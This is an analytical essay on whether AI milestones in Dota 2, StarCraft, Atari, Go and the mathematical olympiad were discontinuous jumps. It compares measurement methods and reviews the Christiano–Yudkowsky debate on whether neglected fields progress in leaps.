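OpenAI switched OpenAI Five off on 22 April 2019, nine days after it beat OG. The same team later trained Rerun, which was stronger but never competed publicly. Rerun's rating was still rising, and the researchers believed it would have kept improving, but they stopped it once they had confirmed that their method worked. Dota 2 therefore has one professional-level record from 2019 and one later, unpublicised improvement, which is one record too few for the start of a trend. It also has no dated baseline, so it isn't a discontinuity and is classed as "neither".

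StarCraft II research continued. *TStarBot-X* (2020) is an open-source study of league training on the full game, and *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes smaller agents for it. More recent work has mostly turned to different problems. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduces a StarCraft II benchmark in which language models can play and be ranked against one another. That could become a new record series, but for a different kind of program. For *Brood War*, *NeuroPAL* (2025) still treats large-scale decisions, such as what to build and when, as an open problem, and contrasts the game with StarCraft II, where deep reinforcement learning has had breakthroughs.

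*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II, six years after the result. The later work it describes improves training methods, for example by separating overall strategy from the control of individual units, but doesn't achieve a higher rating than AlphaStar. On Atari, by contrast, groups outside DeepMind soon began to beat DQN's scores. An Atari experiment needs one graphics card, whereas AlphaStar's final league used 384 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days. A rival would have needed similar computing power to set a record on a game that the press already considered finished.

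"Neither" is therefore the best verdict for AlphaStar too, but it is less certain than for OpenAI Five, because someone could still reconstruct StarCraft's history by testing the old contest winners against rated human players. If the winners turned out to have improved slowly, AlphaStar would count as a discontinuity of several decades, measured against a baseline set by hobbyists and students.

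## Other ways of counting the same results

Whether AlphaStar counts as a discontinuity depends on which older programs make up its history. Other measures of AI progress don't use the years-ahead calculation, but each still needs a starting point for its series, which often determines the result for the four games.

### Time to cross the human range

AI Impacts also measures how long programs take to cross the human range, from a beginner's performance to that of the best human player. This measure needs only two dates, so it works even when nobody recorded scores in between.

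Korzekwa's figure of 21 years for StarCraft is a crossing time of this kind. He dates both the first attempt (the original game's built-in opponent) and beginner-level play to 1998, and he ends the crossing on 19 December 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa at StarCraft II. Starting within StarCraft II instead of with the original game gives a much shorter crossing.

| What marks the start | Date | Years until AlphaStar beat MaNa |
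|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent of the original StarCraft | 1998 | about 21 |
| Built-in opponents of StarCraft II | 2010 | about 8 |
| DeepMind's first agents in the StarCraft II learning environment | August 2017 | 1.3 |
| Tencent's agents, which won some games against Platinum and Diamond players | September 2018 | 0.3 |

The 2017 agents never won a game, so they were still below the human range, while Tencent's were already well inside it. Learning programs therefore took between three and sixteen months to cross the range. Korzekwa's 21 years is instead a fair measure of how long people had to wait for a strong StarCraft program after the first weak one, including all the years in which no large laboratory was working on the game.

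A crossing time also can't show whether progress was steady. The crossing took 21 years, but Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that amateurs could still beat the best *Brood War* bots. On that evidence, programs spent 19 years in the amateur part of the range and less than two years covering the rest.

AI took longer to cross the human performance range in older games. Chess programs needed about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38, from roughly 1956 to 1994. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years, ending when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017. The start date for Go is uncertain because Grace doesn't know how well the first program, from 1968, played, and the claim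 that programs had passed beginners by 1987 rests on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a wiki. Still, an error of five years would change the Go figure by only about a sixth, while an error of one year would be most of the total for StarCraft II.

Programs can cross the range of human performance on a task quickly even after years of prior effort. They took over 14 years to label photographs as well as an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The human range may be narrow on some tasks.

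The time programs take to cross the human range is also shorter if counting starts at a higher level of skill. The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Go both ways. Programs took twenty years to go from worse than children playing under a heavy handicap to better than anyone, or six months to go from never having won a game against a professional to beating a world champion. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second starts near the top of the range.

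AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists no crossing time for Atari, poker or Dota 2. One likely difficulty, which *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes, is that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when a program first matched a beginner. Rough figures for the three games depend heavily on what one counts:

- In poker, ORAC reportedly beat professional-level players in private in 1983, so programs crossed the range almost at once. If private tests don't count, the crossing took about 33 years, from ORAC's public losses in 1984 to Libratus.
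- In Dota 2, OpenAI Five beat an audience team in June 2018 and the world champions ten months later. But the Rerun agent passed a bot that could beat beginners within two weeks of training, and within six weeks it reached the rating of the version that beat the champions.
- In Breakout, learning programs went from 16 percent of the human tester's score to 560 percent in about 17 months, between July 2012 and December 2013. Across all 57 Atari games, no program beat the testers everywhere until 2020.

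### Collections of benchmark results

A researcher could sort a large database of results automatically instead of choosing cases by hand. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) does this for 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public collection. None of the four games is in those fields, but the method shows how an automatic count treats short histories.

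The researchers used a neural network to group record series by shape. Of 1,079 series, 460 rose continuously, 378 came close to their ceiling early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden rise. That last group, about 22 percent of the total, is the closest equivalent to a count of jumps. ImageNet is their example of continuous growth, which agrees with AI Impacts' finding of no substantial discontinuity there.

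The sorting covered only series with at least five records over at least a year. Of the 3,765 benchmarks, 654 had such a series, and about half of all the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. The 22 percent figure therefore describes benchmarks that researchers kept returning to and leaves out most of the neglected ones.

Benchmark B, the hypothetical test on which a professional team scored 60 a year after its makers scored 32, has too few records to qualify. If later teams raised the record to 66, 71 and 77, it would have the required five, but it would probably be grouped with benchmarks that rise early and flatten, because its biggest gain came at the start. If the makers had posted their 32 in 2010, the seven idle years would look like stagnation, and the score of 60 would probably be classed as a late burst. Ott and colleagues recognise that a flat stretch can come from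 a lack of research interest, but sorting benchmarks by the shape of their progress can't distinguish that from a hard problem.

The same researchers also measure the size of each gain:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

The first record serves only as a starting point, so it can never count as a gain. Each gain is divided by the total progress since that record, so its share shrinks as others set new records. On Benchmark B, the professional team's 28-point gain makes up 82 percent of all progress after the record of 66, 72 percent after 71, and 62 percent after 77. AI Impacts' figure in years, by contrast, depends only on what came before the gain.

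Missing results are another problem. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers against the database and estimated that it holds about a third of all record-setting results. When intermediate records are missing, several small steps look like one large one, so some of the 241 bursts may come from gaps in the data. Gaps could also hide real jumps by keeping a series under the five-record minimum.

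*Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, is a smaller collection that does include games. It contains 1,702 results gathered for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF took data from blog posts, websites and review articles, and used research papers to fill the gaps. Contributors could enter any result that was at or near the best when it came out. The weak linear agents from Alberta qualified, so most of the Atari series begin in July 2012 and include the first jump.

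In the EFF data, the two Alberta scores on Breakout are dated 14 July 2012 (6.1) and 19 July 2012 (5.2). Because the better score came first, Breakout had only one record before DQN, so AI Impacts' rule gives no figure. The next entry, 225, is DQN's score in its best single game, listed alongside averages.

On the Atari game Alien the order is reversed, so the calculation can be done. The first agent scored 103 and the second scored 939 five days later, a pace of about 61,000 points a year. At that pace, the record would have reached DQN's score of 3,069 in another 13 days, but that score was published in February 2015, two years and seven months later. The years-ahead formula therefore gives the absurd result that DQN was about two and a half years late.

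Some of EFF's other Atari series start later. The Berzerk series begins in September 2015 with two scores from DQN, so DQN, which produced the jump on other games, is the baseline there. The notebook lists StarCraft as a metric with no result, and the lists of strategy and video games don't include poker or Dota 2. EFF hasn't updated the project since 2017, so it doesn't include AlphaStar.

*Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games*, a chart from the long-run trends website Our World in Data, starts later still. It shows average performance on the 57 games relative to humans. In a 2025 test copy of the site, the first point is Rainbow, on 6 October 2017, nearly four years after DeepMind's first Atari paper. The published chart may differ, but if it matches the copy, it shows Rainbow, R2D2 and MuZero setting records in turn and omits DQN and the linear agents. R2D2 would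 then have only one predecessor, so the earliest result that AI Impacts' rule could test would be MuZero, in 2019.

Another Our World in Data chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, sets human performance at 0 and each series' initial score at −100, however good or bad that score was. Suppose people score 80 on Benchmark B. If the series starts with the makers' 32, the professional team's 60 appears at −42, more than halfway to human level in one step. If the compilers left out the makers' test, the same 60 becomes the initial score and appears at −100.

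### Forecasts of what a laboratory could do

Expert forecasts offer a baseline that doesn't depend on old scores. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied, about a fifth of those invited. Each respondent estimated when milestones drawn at random from a list of 32 would become feasible.

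The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year. According to Grace, it then added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." In 2016 a program might have played StarCraft badly because the problem was too hard for anybody, or because no rich laboratory had tried. A series of records reflects both causes, while the survey question is only about difficulty.

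| Milestone | People asked | Median forecast | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 years, around the start of 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 24 | 6 years, mid-2022 | AlphaStar beat MaNa in December 2018 and reached Grandmaster in 2019 |
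| Beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge | 38 | 8.8 years, early 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 games in 2020 |

Each result came before the median date, but only the Atari one fairly closely matches its question. Grace thought Agent57 had more likely than not settled the forecast. The 57 games are only a small part of the Atari library, but researchers had picked 50 of them at random from a longer list, so she expected a well-funded lab to manage the remaining Atari 2600 games within a year.

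The poker question is harder to settle because the World Series includes several kinds of poker and Pluribus played only one. A reader of Grace's post added that a tournament is quite random, so an ordinary player would occasionally win one but have almost no chance in the long matches researchers use to test programs. For StarCraft, AlphaStar didn't play from video, and its ladder rating doesn't show that it could beat the very best players. The later survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) still includes the StarCraft question.

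The tasks may have become feasible even earlier than the table shows. A task is feasible up to a year before anyone completes it, because a laboratory needs that time to do the work. If DeepMind beat MaNa in December 2018, a version of the task with AlphaStar's easier interface was feasible by the end of 2017. By the same reasoning, the Atari milestone was feasible by spring 2019, about three years after the survey, whereas the median respondent had expected it to take nearly nine.

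So the respondents underestimated what laboratories could do on Atari. If they followed the instruction, the error wasn't caused by laboratories being more willing to try than they expected. This is useful evidence about a benchmark without a usable history, but it isn't evidence of a discontinuity, since people can misjudge a smooth trend as easily as a sudden change.

The Atari forecast also depended on how the question was asked. The surveyors asked some people for the chance of success by a given year and others for the year when the chance would reach a given level. Only about 20 people answered each version. The median answers to both versions gave an even chance after ten years, but one version implied a 90 percent chance within 15 years and the other only 60 percent within 20. The published 8.8 comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

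Under this wording, a success proves that a task was feasible, but if nobody succeeds, the forecast may be wrong or the laboratories may not have tried. The same survey gave a median of three years for beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds. By April 2020 no program had done it, despite a yearly competition. Grace's readers wondered why it was harder than expected, and one suggested that perhaps no major laboratory with enough computing power had tried, in which case the forecast could have been right.

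To get round this problem when he scored the survey's forecasts, Levermore (2023) counted a milestone only if somebody had publicly met it, so his test was stricter than the question the respondents had answered. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones to be met by then, and ten were. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* reports a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Levermore found that the forecasts would have scored worse if the experts had put everything 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner.

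A score of 0.21 is only a little better than always answering 50 percent, but it is not evidence that the experts generally forecast too late. The large error on Atari therefore reflects something about that task, or luck, rather than a tendency to forecast late. Levermore changed his verdict on StarCraft after publishing, which shows that these totals depend heavily on how strictly one reads the questions.

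### Citations as a test of lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a test that needs no benchmark on his blog, Overcoming Bias, while disputing the idea that one AI project might pull far ahead of the others. He thinks this would require progress to be unusually "lumpy", with most of it arriving in a few big advances. In most fields, he argues, most of the value comes from many small innovations.

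Bigger advances generally attract more citations, so a lumpier field should have more unequal citation counts. To compare fields, one divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. According to research that Hanson cites, these adjusted counts have nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, even if only in the last few years, its distribution should have a fatter tail of hugely cited papers. Hanson predicted no large difference but didn't report a measurement.

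The test avoids the problem of neglected benchmarks, since its result doesn't depend on whether Benchmark B had a score in 2014. It also covers a whole field, which guards against choosing famous cases. Hanson applies the same thinking to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, which others had offered as proof of lumpiness. He compares it to one very large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

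Hanson later acknowledged a weakness, that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field instead of its size. If the best paper in every field got ten times the average number of citations simply because it was the best, the citation curves would be identical even if that paper was slightly better than the next in one field and a hundred times more important in another. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but it doesn't seem far-fetched, since researchers in every field need some paper to cite as the standard reference. He also suggested looking at patents, where the value of each advance might be easier to observe.

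The test has a more basic limit for the four games, because a record can jump even when the research behind it advances in small steps. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the small improvements behind it increased the largest nuclear explosion anyone could make on its own, and then the record went from zero to 22 kilotons. DQN also relied largely on existing techniques. Citations could be spread across all that earlier work, which would make the field appear to advance in ordinary steps even though the record on Breakout went from 6 to 168.

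## The argument that jumps come where few people are working

Hanson's citation test treats AI research as a single field that is either lumpy or smooth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects metrics to jump far more when few people have been trying to improve them. He defended this view in the autumn of 2021 in written conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If Christiano is right, a leap on a neglected game is ordinary, and forecasters can learn little from it about fields where thousands of people compete.

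### What makes a jump likely

In the transcript of Christiano and Yudkowsky's November exchange, Christiano names three things that affect the chance of a jump: how fast the metric was already improving, how many people had worked on it and how directly, and how large and targeted the new project is. If two students set the record, a professional team is fairly likely to beat it by a wide margin. The team is much less likely to do so if hundreds of engineers have been slowly raising the record for ten years. The chance of a jump shrinks gradually as earlier effort grows, but it never reaches zero.

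He also argues that jumps should be rarer where the stakes are higher, because many people usually work on a task that is worth a lot of money. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would be worth more than almost anything, so he expects an enormous amount of work on it before it arrives. Among the fields he ranked by how crowded they were, learning Atari games from very little practice was the least crowded, followed by language models in 2016, and language models and computer vision in 2021 were the most crowded. He thought anything close to transformative AI would be far more crowded than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

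Christiano says both claims describe what usually happens, and he says what would count against them. He would be surprised if a major application came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field, for example if an Atari paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work. Much larger teams, at laboratories with over $100 million in funding, were already working on robots.

In a September conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on forecasting AI, discussed why neglect and low stakes tend to go together. Christiano's example was the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which had to improve a great deal before it mattered to anyone. Few people worked on aeroplanes in 1903 partly because an aeroplane of that quality was of little use, and as aeroplanes improved, aviation became an industry. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the most extreme exception that is still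 plausible, and even there the country that built the first one was already spending more on munitions than any other.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that this reasoning can excuse any jump afterwards, because somebody can usually argue that nobody had tried very hard before. Christiano answers that his view doesn't need to excuse jumps, since it gives each one a probability. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, and a fair count must also include all the new projects that improved on a record only slightly.

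That answer works if someone estimates the earlier effort before seeing the result, which is difficult because laboratories rarely say how many people worked on something that failed.

Yudkowsky also thinks the research that leads to transformative AI may be neglected. He imagines an investor over the past few million years whose goal was the fastest animal. That investor would have funded the muscles and tendons of cheetahs and ignored the ancestors of humans, who were slow runners. Intelligence made humans fast only when they could build vehicles, and by then they already dominated the planet. Similarly, companies might invest heavily in narrow, profitable systems while a more general kind of AI attracts little money, because it isn't yet the best way to do anything profitable.

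Christiano accepts that an early general AI might be a poor robot. But he thinks a mediocre version would be extremely valuable for research, especially AI research, and that investors would notice this years before the technology could do anything drastic. The two men therefore disagree about a factual question, namely how useful general AI becomes before it becomes dangerous.

Yudkowsky also doubts that high stakes make people react early. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research and lower barriers to entry, yet in September 2021 he saw sharp price swings linked to Evergrande, a troubled Chinese company, weeks after he had read about its problems. Christiano pointed out that the whole market had fallen only about 4 percent over those weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the larger swings in prices closely tied to Evergrande. A few weeks of one company's troubles are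 weak evidence either way.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that if Christiano can set aside a jump on an unprofitable benchmark, he shouldn't rely on smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks. Most of the smooth benchmark graphs that people cite in support of gradual progress come from tasks that made nobody much money. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. On that view, effort is the important variable and profit is only a sign of it, so the smooth graphs would still count as evidence wherever many people had worked on the benchmark.

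Christiano offered to settle the matter by betting on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably in AI. He suggested language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robotics and translation. Yudkowsky found it hard to name one because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable. He later added that even jerky progress looks slow almost all the time. Christiano would therefore win a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. This position is coherent, but it means that telling the two views apart would take dozens of bets.

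### Where a field ends

A reader of the November transcript objected that Christiano's prediction depends on how one defines a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight, if balloons and airships count. Similarly, a start-up that beats a large company may have been the only one working on its particular problem, even though many people work on software. After a jump, a defender of the theory can always define the field narrowly. If a small group discovered some "Technology X" that led to transformative AI, the defender could say that few people had been working on Technology X.

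In a reply that is evidently his, Christiano defines a field by its goal. If a goal is obviously valuable, people will try many routes to it, and work on any of them counts as work in the field. He also argues that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new method until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people invest in it well before that, as they did with digital computers and cars. Observers can then see the new method catching up and estimate when it will overtake the old one.

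The reply allows one exception. A private project may put in 20 person-years before it announces anything, so progress that was gradual to its staff looks like a leap to outsiders. OpenAI Five fits this description well. Christiano thought such cases were becoming rarer.

The objector was not persuaded, arguing that a qualitatively new idea may not raise the record much at first but can change the slope of the trend, so that extrapolating the old trend still fails. The objector thought it wouldn't be very surprising if such an idea arrived within the next decade.

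Another reader suggested replacing crowdedness with two quantities, the effort that goes into a field and how lumpy the available discoveries are. More effort always makes progress smoother, since there are more discoveries to average over. But if a field has only a few important discoveries to make, progress might not be smooth even with trillions of dollars of investment. Christiano's argument requires moderate lumpiness, and we can't tell from the amount of money in AI whether the lumpiness is moderate.

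The boundary problem is fairly mild for benchmarks, because one can count the people who were trying to raise a particular score, even if they borrowed methods from elsewhere. The objection is much stronger for transformative AI, which has no agreed metric. Someone could accept that progress on neglected benchmarks jumps more often and still not know whether the decisive work on transformative AI will happen in a crowded field.

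### Measuring progress against effort

Plotting the record against cumulative effort, meaning all the effort anyone has put into the metric so far, instead of against the date can make the claim about benchmarks exact. Suppose amateurs work on Benchmark C, and the record rises three points each time cumulative effort doubles. The amateurs double it every four years. In 2017 a laboratory adds a thousand times the existing total.

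| Year | Total spent so far | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $5,000 | 20 |
| 2012 | $10,000 | 23 |
| 2016 | $20,000 | 26 |
| 2017 (laboratory) | $20 million | 56 |

The rule behind the table is:

record = 26 + 3 × log₂(total spent ÷ $20,000)

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which add 30 points. The amateurs had been gaining 0.75 points a year, so the laboratory made 40 years of progress at once. Only one year had passed, so its result is 39 years ahead of trend, well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The same result is on trend when the score is plotted against effort instead of time.

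The rule also predicts that a team spending about $200,000 in 2017 would have reached roughly 36, and one spending $2 million roughly 46. If the laboratory keeps spending $20 million a year, the record rises by three points in 2018, 1.8 in 2019 and 1.2 in 2020. Progress is faster than in the amateur years at first, then slows unless the budget keeps growing. A forecaster who treated the three points gained in 2018 as the new yearly trend would be too optimistic.

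Testing this on a real benchmark would require a list of records with the total effort behind each one, measured in a common unit and including failed attempts. The amateurs' history alone isn't enough, because their effort and the date rose together, so nobody can tell whether extra work or cheaper computers moved the record. If cheaper computers were responsible for half of the gain, each doubling of effort is worth only 1.5 points and the laboratory should have reached 41. The same four records would then show a genuine leap, because the laboratory's actual 56 would be 15 points above the effort line, equivalent to another ten doublings of effort or 20 years of the old trend.

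The most useful data would come from teams of different sizes that attempted the same benchmark in the same year, because they would have had roughly the same computers and published methods. A researcher could also check across many benchmarks whether the largest jumps occurred where the ratio of new to old effort was largest. AI Impacts began to record effort in its catalogue but left most of the cells blank.

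The curve could be wrong in several ways. A method may have a ceiling, as the linear Atari agents probably did on Breakout, in which case spending more on it would barely improve the score. Or there may be a minimum amount of effort below which scores don't gradually rise. AlphaStar's training, for example, failed without recordings of human games. Effort concentrated in one year also probably produces less progress than the same effort spread over decades, because people duplicate one another's work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. A laboratory that matched the curve in a single year would therefore have done better than the comparison suggests.

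A harder problem is that laboratories choose when to enter, and they tend to choose tasks that a new method has just brought within reach. Big budgets and big jumps would then appear together even if the new method caused both. Effort would still predict where jumps happen, but giving the same budget to a randomly chosen neglected benchmark would produce much less improvement.

### How far ahead was AlphaZero?

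Go has a better record than most of the games because programmers had worked on it for decades. Players measure skill differences in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player places on the board at the start to make the game even. Christiano and colleagues discuss a graph, drawn before AlphaGo, that shows programs gaining about one stone a year from 1980. In 2012 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

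By Christiano's account, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind first described was roughly on trend, since it was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs and appeared about four years later. He attributes one of those stones to the greater computing power it used during play. DeepMind then kept improving the system, and the best version gained about eight more stones. Christiano calls that version AlphaZero, but the chart he cites comes from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system that played only Go.

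His estimate of the final lead rose during the conversation. He first put it at about five or six years, measuring in stones. He then switched to Elo, a rating based on game results, in which a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. The final system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and he took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year. That makes 16 years of progress in five years, a lead of 11 years. At least two years of that lead came from better hardware during play, and ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. He settled on "probably 10 years ahead" and acknowledged that this was a lot more than five.

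Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, so small choices decide the verdict:

| How the lead is calculated | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| From the 2012 programs, at 200 Elo points a year | 11 |
| From the 2012 programs, at one stone (230 points) a year | 9 |
| From the first published AlphaGo, about two years earlier, at one stone a year | 6 |

The last row is closest to AI Impacts' practice of measuring each new record from the one before. By that method, neither the first AlphaGo nor its successor was a discontinuity, because DeepMind published an intermediate version. If DeepMind had kept the first AlphaGo private, its successor would have been a borderline case.

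Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit, because someone could have searched for a measure that made the history look smooth. He thought the step from strong amateur to top professional in four years was enormous, and he wondered whether the 2012 programs were as strong as reported outside narrow test conditions. Christiano replied that his stones were fixed amounts of Elo and that the graph dated from 2014, before anyone could have adjusted it to fit AlphaGo. The doubt about the 2012 programs matters more, because if they were a stone weaker than reported and the earlier rate is unchanged, the measured lead grows by about a year, which is enough to raise the 9 in the table to the threshold.

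In a related transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what AlphaGo shows. Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in Go with very little new technology, so small technical steps can produce large changes in performance. By Christiano's figures, the first AlphaGo barely broke the trend, although it was a prototype that was still improving quickly. He attributes this speed to the "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind, and says the prototype involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for the labour behind the earlier programs. Without them, nobody can tell whether a lead of about ten years is more than the extra effort should have produced.

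### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a new Atari program, EfficientZero, might refute Christiano's view. He believed that DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, the program EfficientZero improved on.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which turns the screen into a compact list of numbers called a state. MuZero predicts the next state for each possible move and searches through these predictions for a good sequence of moves. It learns to predict only from the rewards it earned, estimates of how well the game will go and the moves it chose, which provide very little information per screen. EfficientZero also converts the real next screen into a state after a move and trains its prediction to match. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so each screen provides much more to learn from.

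The benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. EfficientZero's mean human-normalised score was 2.7 times the previous best, and its median was 2.8 times. Yudkowsky thought these ratios meant little, since a score can double without much change in ability, and wanted to know how much more practice the previous best program would need to match EfficientZero. The writer Gwern estimated about four times as much by extending a line on a graph. The paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team hadn't measured it.

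Christiano guessed that learning speed on this benchmark had risen fourfold in one year, twofold the next with MuZero, and fourfold the year after with EfficientZero. If those guesses are right, speed had risen eightfold in the two years before EfficientZero. EfficientZero was then about four months ahead of trend assuming steady percentage growth, and about six years ahead assuming a straight line. Neither lead is large enough to count as a discontinuity. Even a tenfold gain would have been only about 14 months ahead of the percentage trend, although Yudkowsky said a tenfold improvement could drive the kind of abrupt change he worries about. When a field is already improving this fast, measuring a gain in years of progress can make a very large one look ordinary.

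The dispute was about prior effort as well as the size of the gain, because Christiano's view depends on both. He pointed out that MuZero wasn't designed for such short training and didn't hold the record on this benchmark when it came out. In late 2020 the record belonged to a much smaller academic group, whose program, SPR, already predicted states but didn't search ahead. Combining the two published methods would probably have beaten both. If DeepMind had worked on the benchmark about as hard as EfficientZero's makers did and made little progress, he would have given a similar new project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of a big gain.

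Richard Ngo, another participant, thought this created a different problem for Christiano, because DeepMind believed that learning quickly and playing Atari were steps towards advanced AI and so should have been working on the benchmark. Christiano answered that learning to play all 57 games, as Agent57 did, was a more interesting problem than learning one of them extremely fast, and that DeepMind was spending less and less of its time on Atari.

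Beth Barnes then asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the same trick before it cared about learning speed, found that it didn't help and ignored it for a while. The day after the discussion began, Christiano noticed that DeepMind had just published a similar method, tested mainly on other environments. So DeepMind had not been far behind, and it had not been aiming at the Atari score.

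Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and didn't challenge Christiano's view. He later conceded a point to Christiano, though both noted that the true size of the gain was still unknown. The episode does little to confirm the theory about effort, because both the jump and the earlier effort were small. It does show how the theory works in practice, since outsiders couldn't tell how neglected the benchmark had been until an insider told them, after the result was known.

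### A forecast about the mathematical olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually put probabilities on one event, an AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, school students get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach that score in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent.

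Christiano gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. He at first ruled out a gold by 2025, then raised his estimate after looking at past exam papers, because four problems are sometimes enough for a gold and many of the easier ones suit machines. He expected a success would most likely come from a specialised theorem prover in a lucky year.

Christiano proposed to count an AI winning gold as one "bit" of credit to Yudkowsky, who had given it twice the probability. An observer who had trusted both forecasters equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, the same observer would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was exactly right, a bet at these odds would move the observer towards him by about a twentieth of a bit on average, so it would take around 20 such bets to produce one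 bit.

Christiano also said that a gold would lead him to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and of a hard takeoff, in which AI transforms the world very abruptly, from 30 percent to 50. But he said in advance that the bet's result would reveal little about his theory that crowded fields progress smoothly, because people had invested little in theorem proving and it had almost no trend to extrapolate.

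In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems earned a silver-medal score by solving four of the six problems. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five problems within the time limit, without tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts both scores at 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, and says prediction markets had rated a gold that year unlikely. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists it had hired. A commenter on the original bet reports that the linked prediction market settled as "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

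*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against simple comparisons between such results. He said a contestant who might miss a bronze under exam conditions could reliably win gold with more time, with teammates working in parallel, or with a leader who submits only the best attempt. He declined to comment on any score if the AI's developers hadn't disclosed their method before the contest.

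Yudkowsky can claim his bit of credit, and Christiano can't easily blame a low medal threshold, because he had imagined a gold in a year when 28 points or fewer would be enough and the 2025 models needed 35. The winners were general language models, not the specialised provers he had thought most likely to succeed. In a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, evidently written by Christiano before the 2025 contest, he says that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

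But that comment describes several years of fast progress, and a wrong forecast about speed doesn't establish that there was a jump. The last step looks fairly small. Before the contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, noted that the baseline was already high. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals mainly showed better reliability. By the American team coach's ratings, the five solved problems were easy or medium, and a Google model had solved a harder one from the American olympiad by May. No AI system solved the sixth problem, which was exceptionally hard, so the result didn't contradict Christiano's more confident forecast about the hardest problem.

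It is hard to say how much effort went into the gold. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on an investor's website, OpenAI's researchers describe a core team of three and a final push of about two months, which comes to about half a person-year. Noam Brown, one of the three, had earlier built Libratus. He contrasted the olympiad work with his game-playing projects, which took years and produced systems that could do only one thing.

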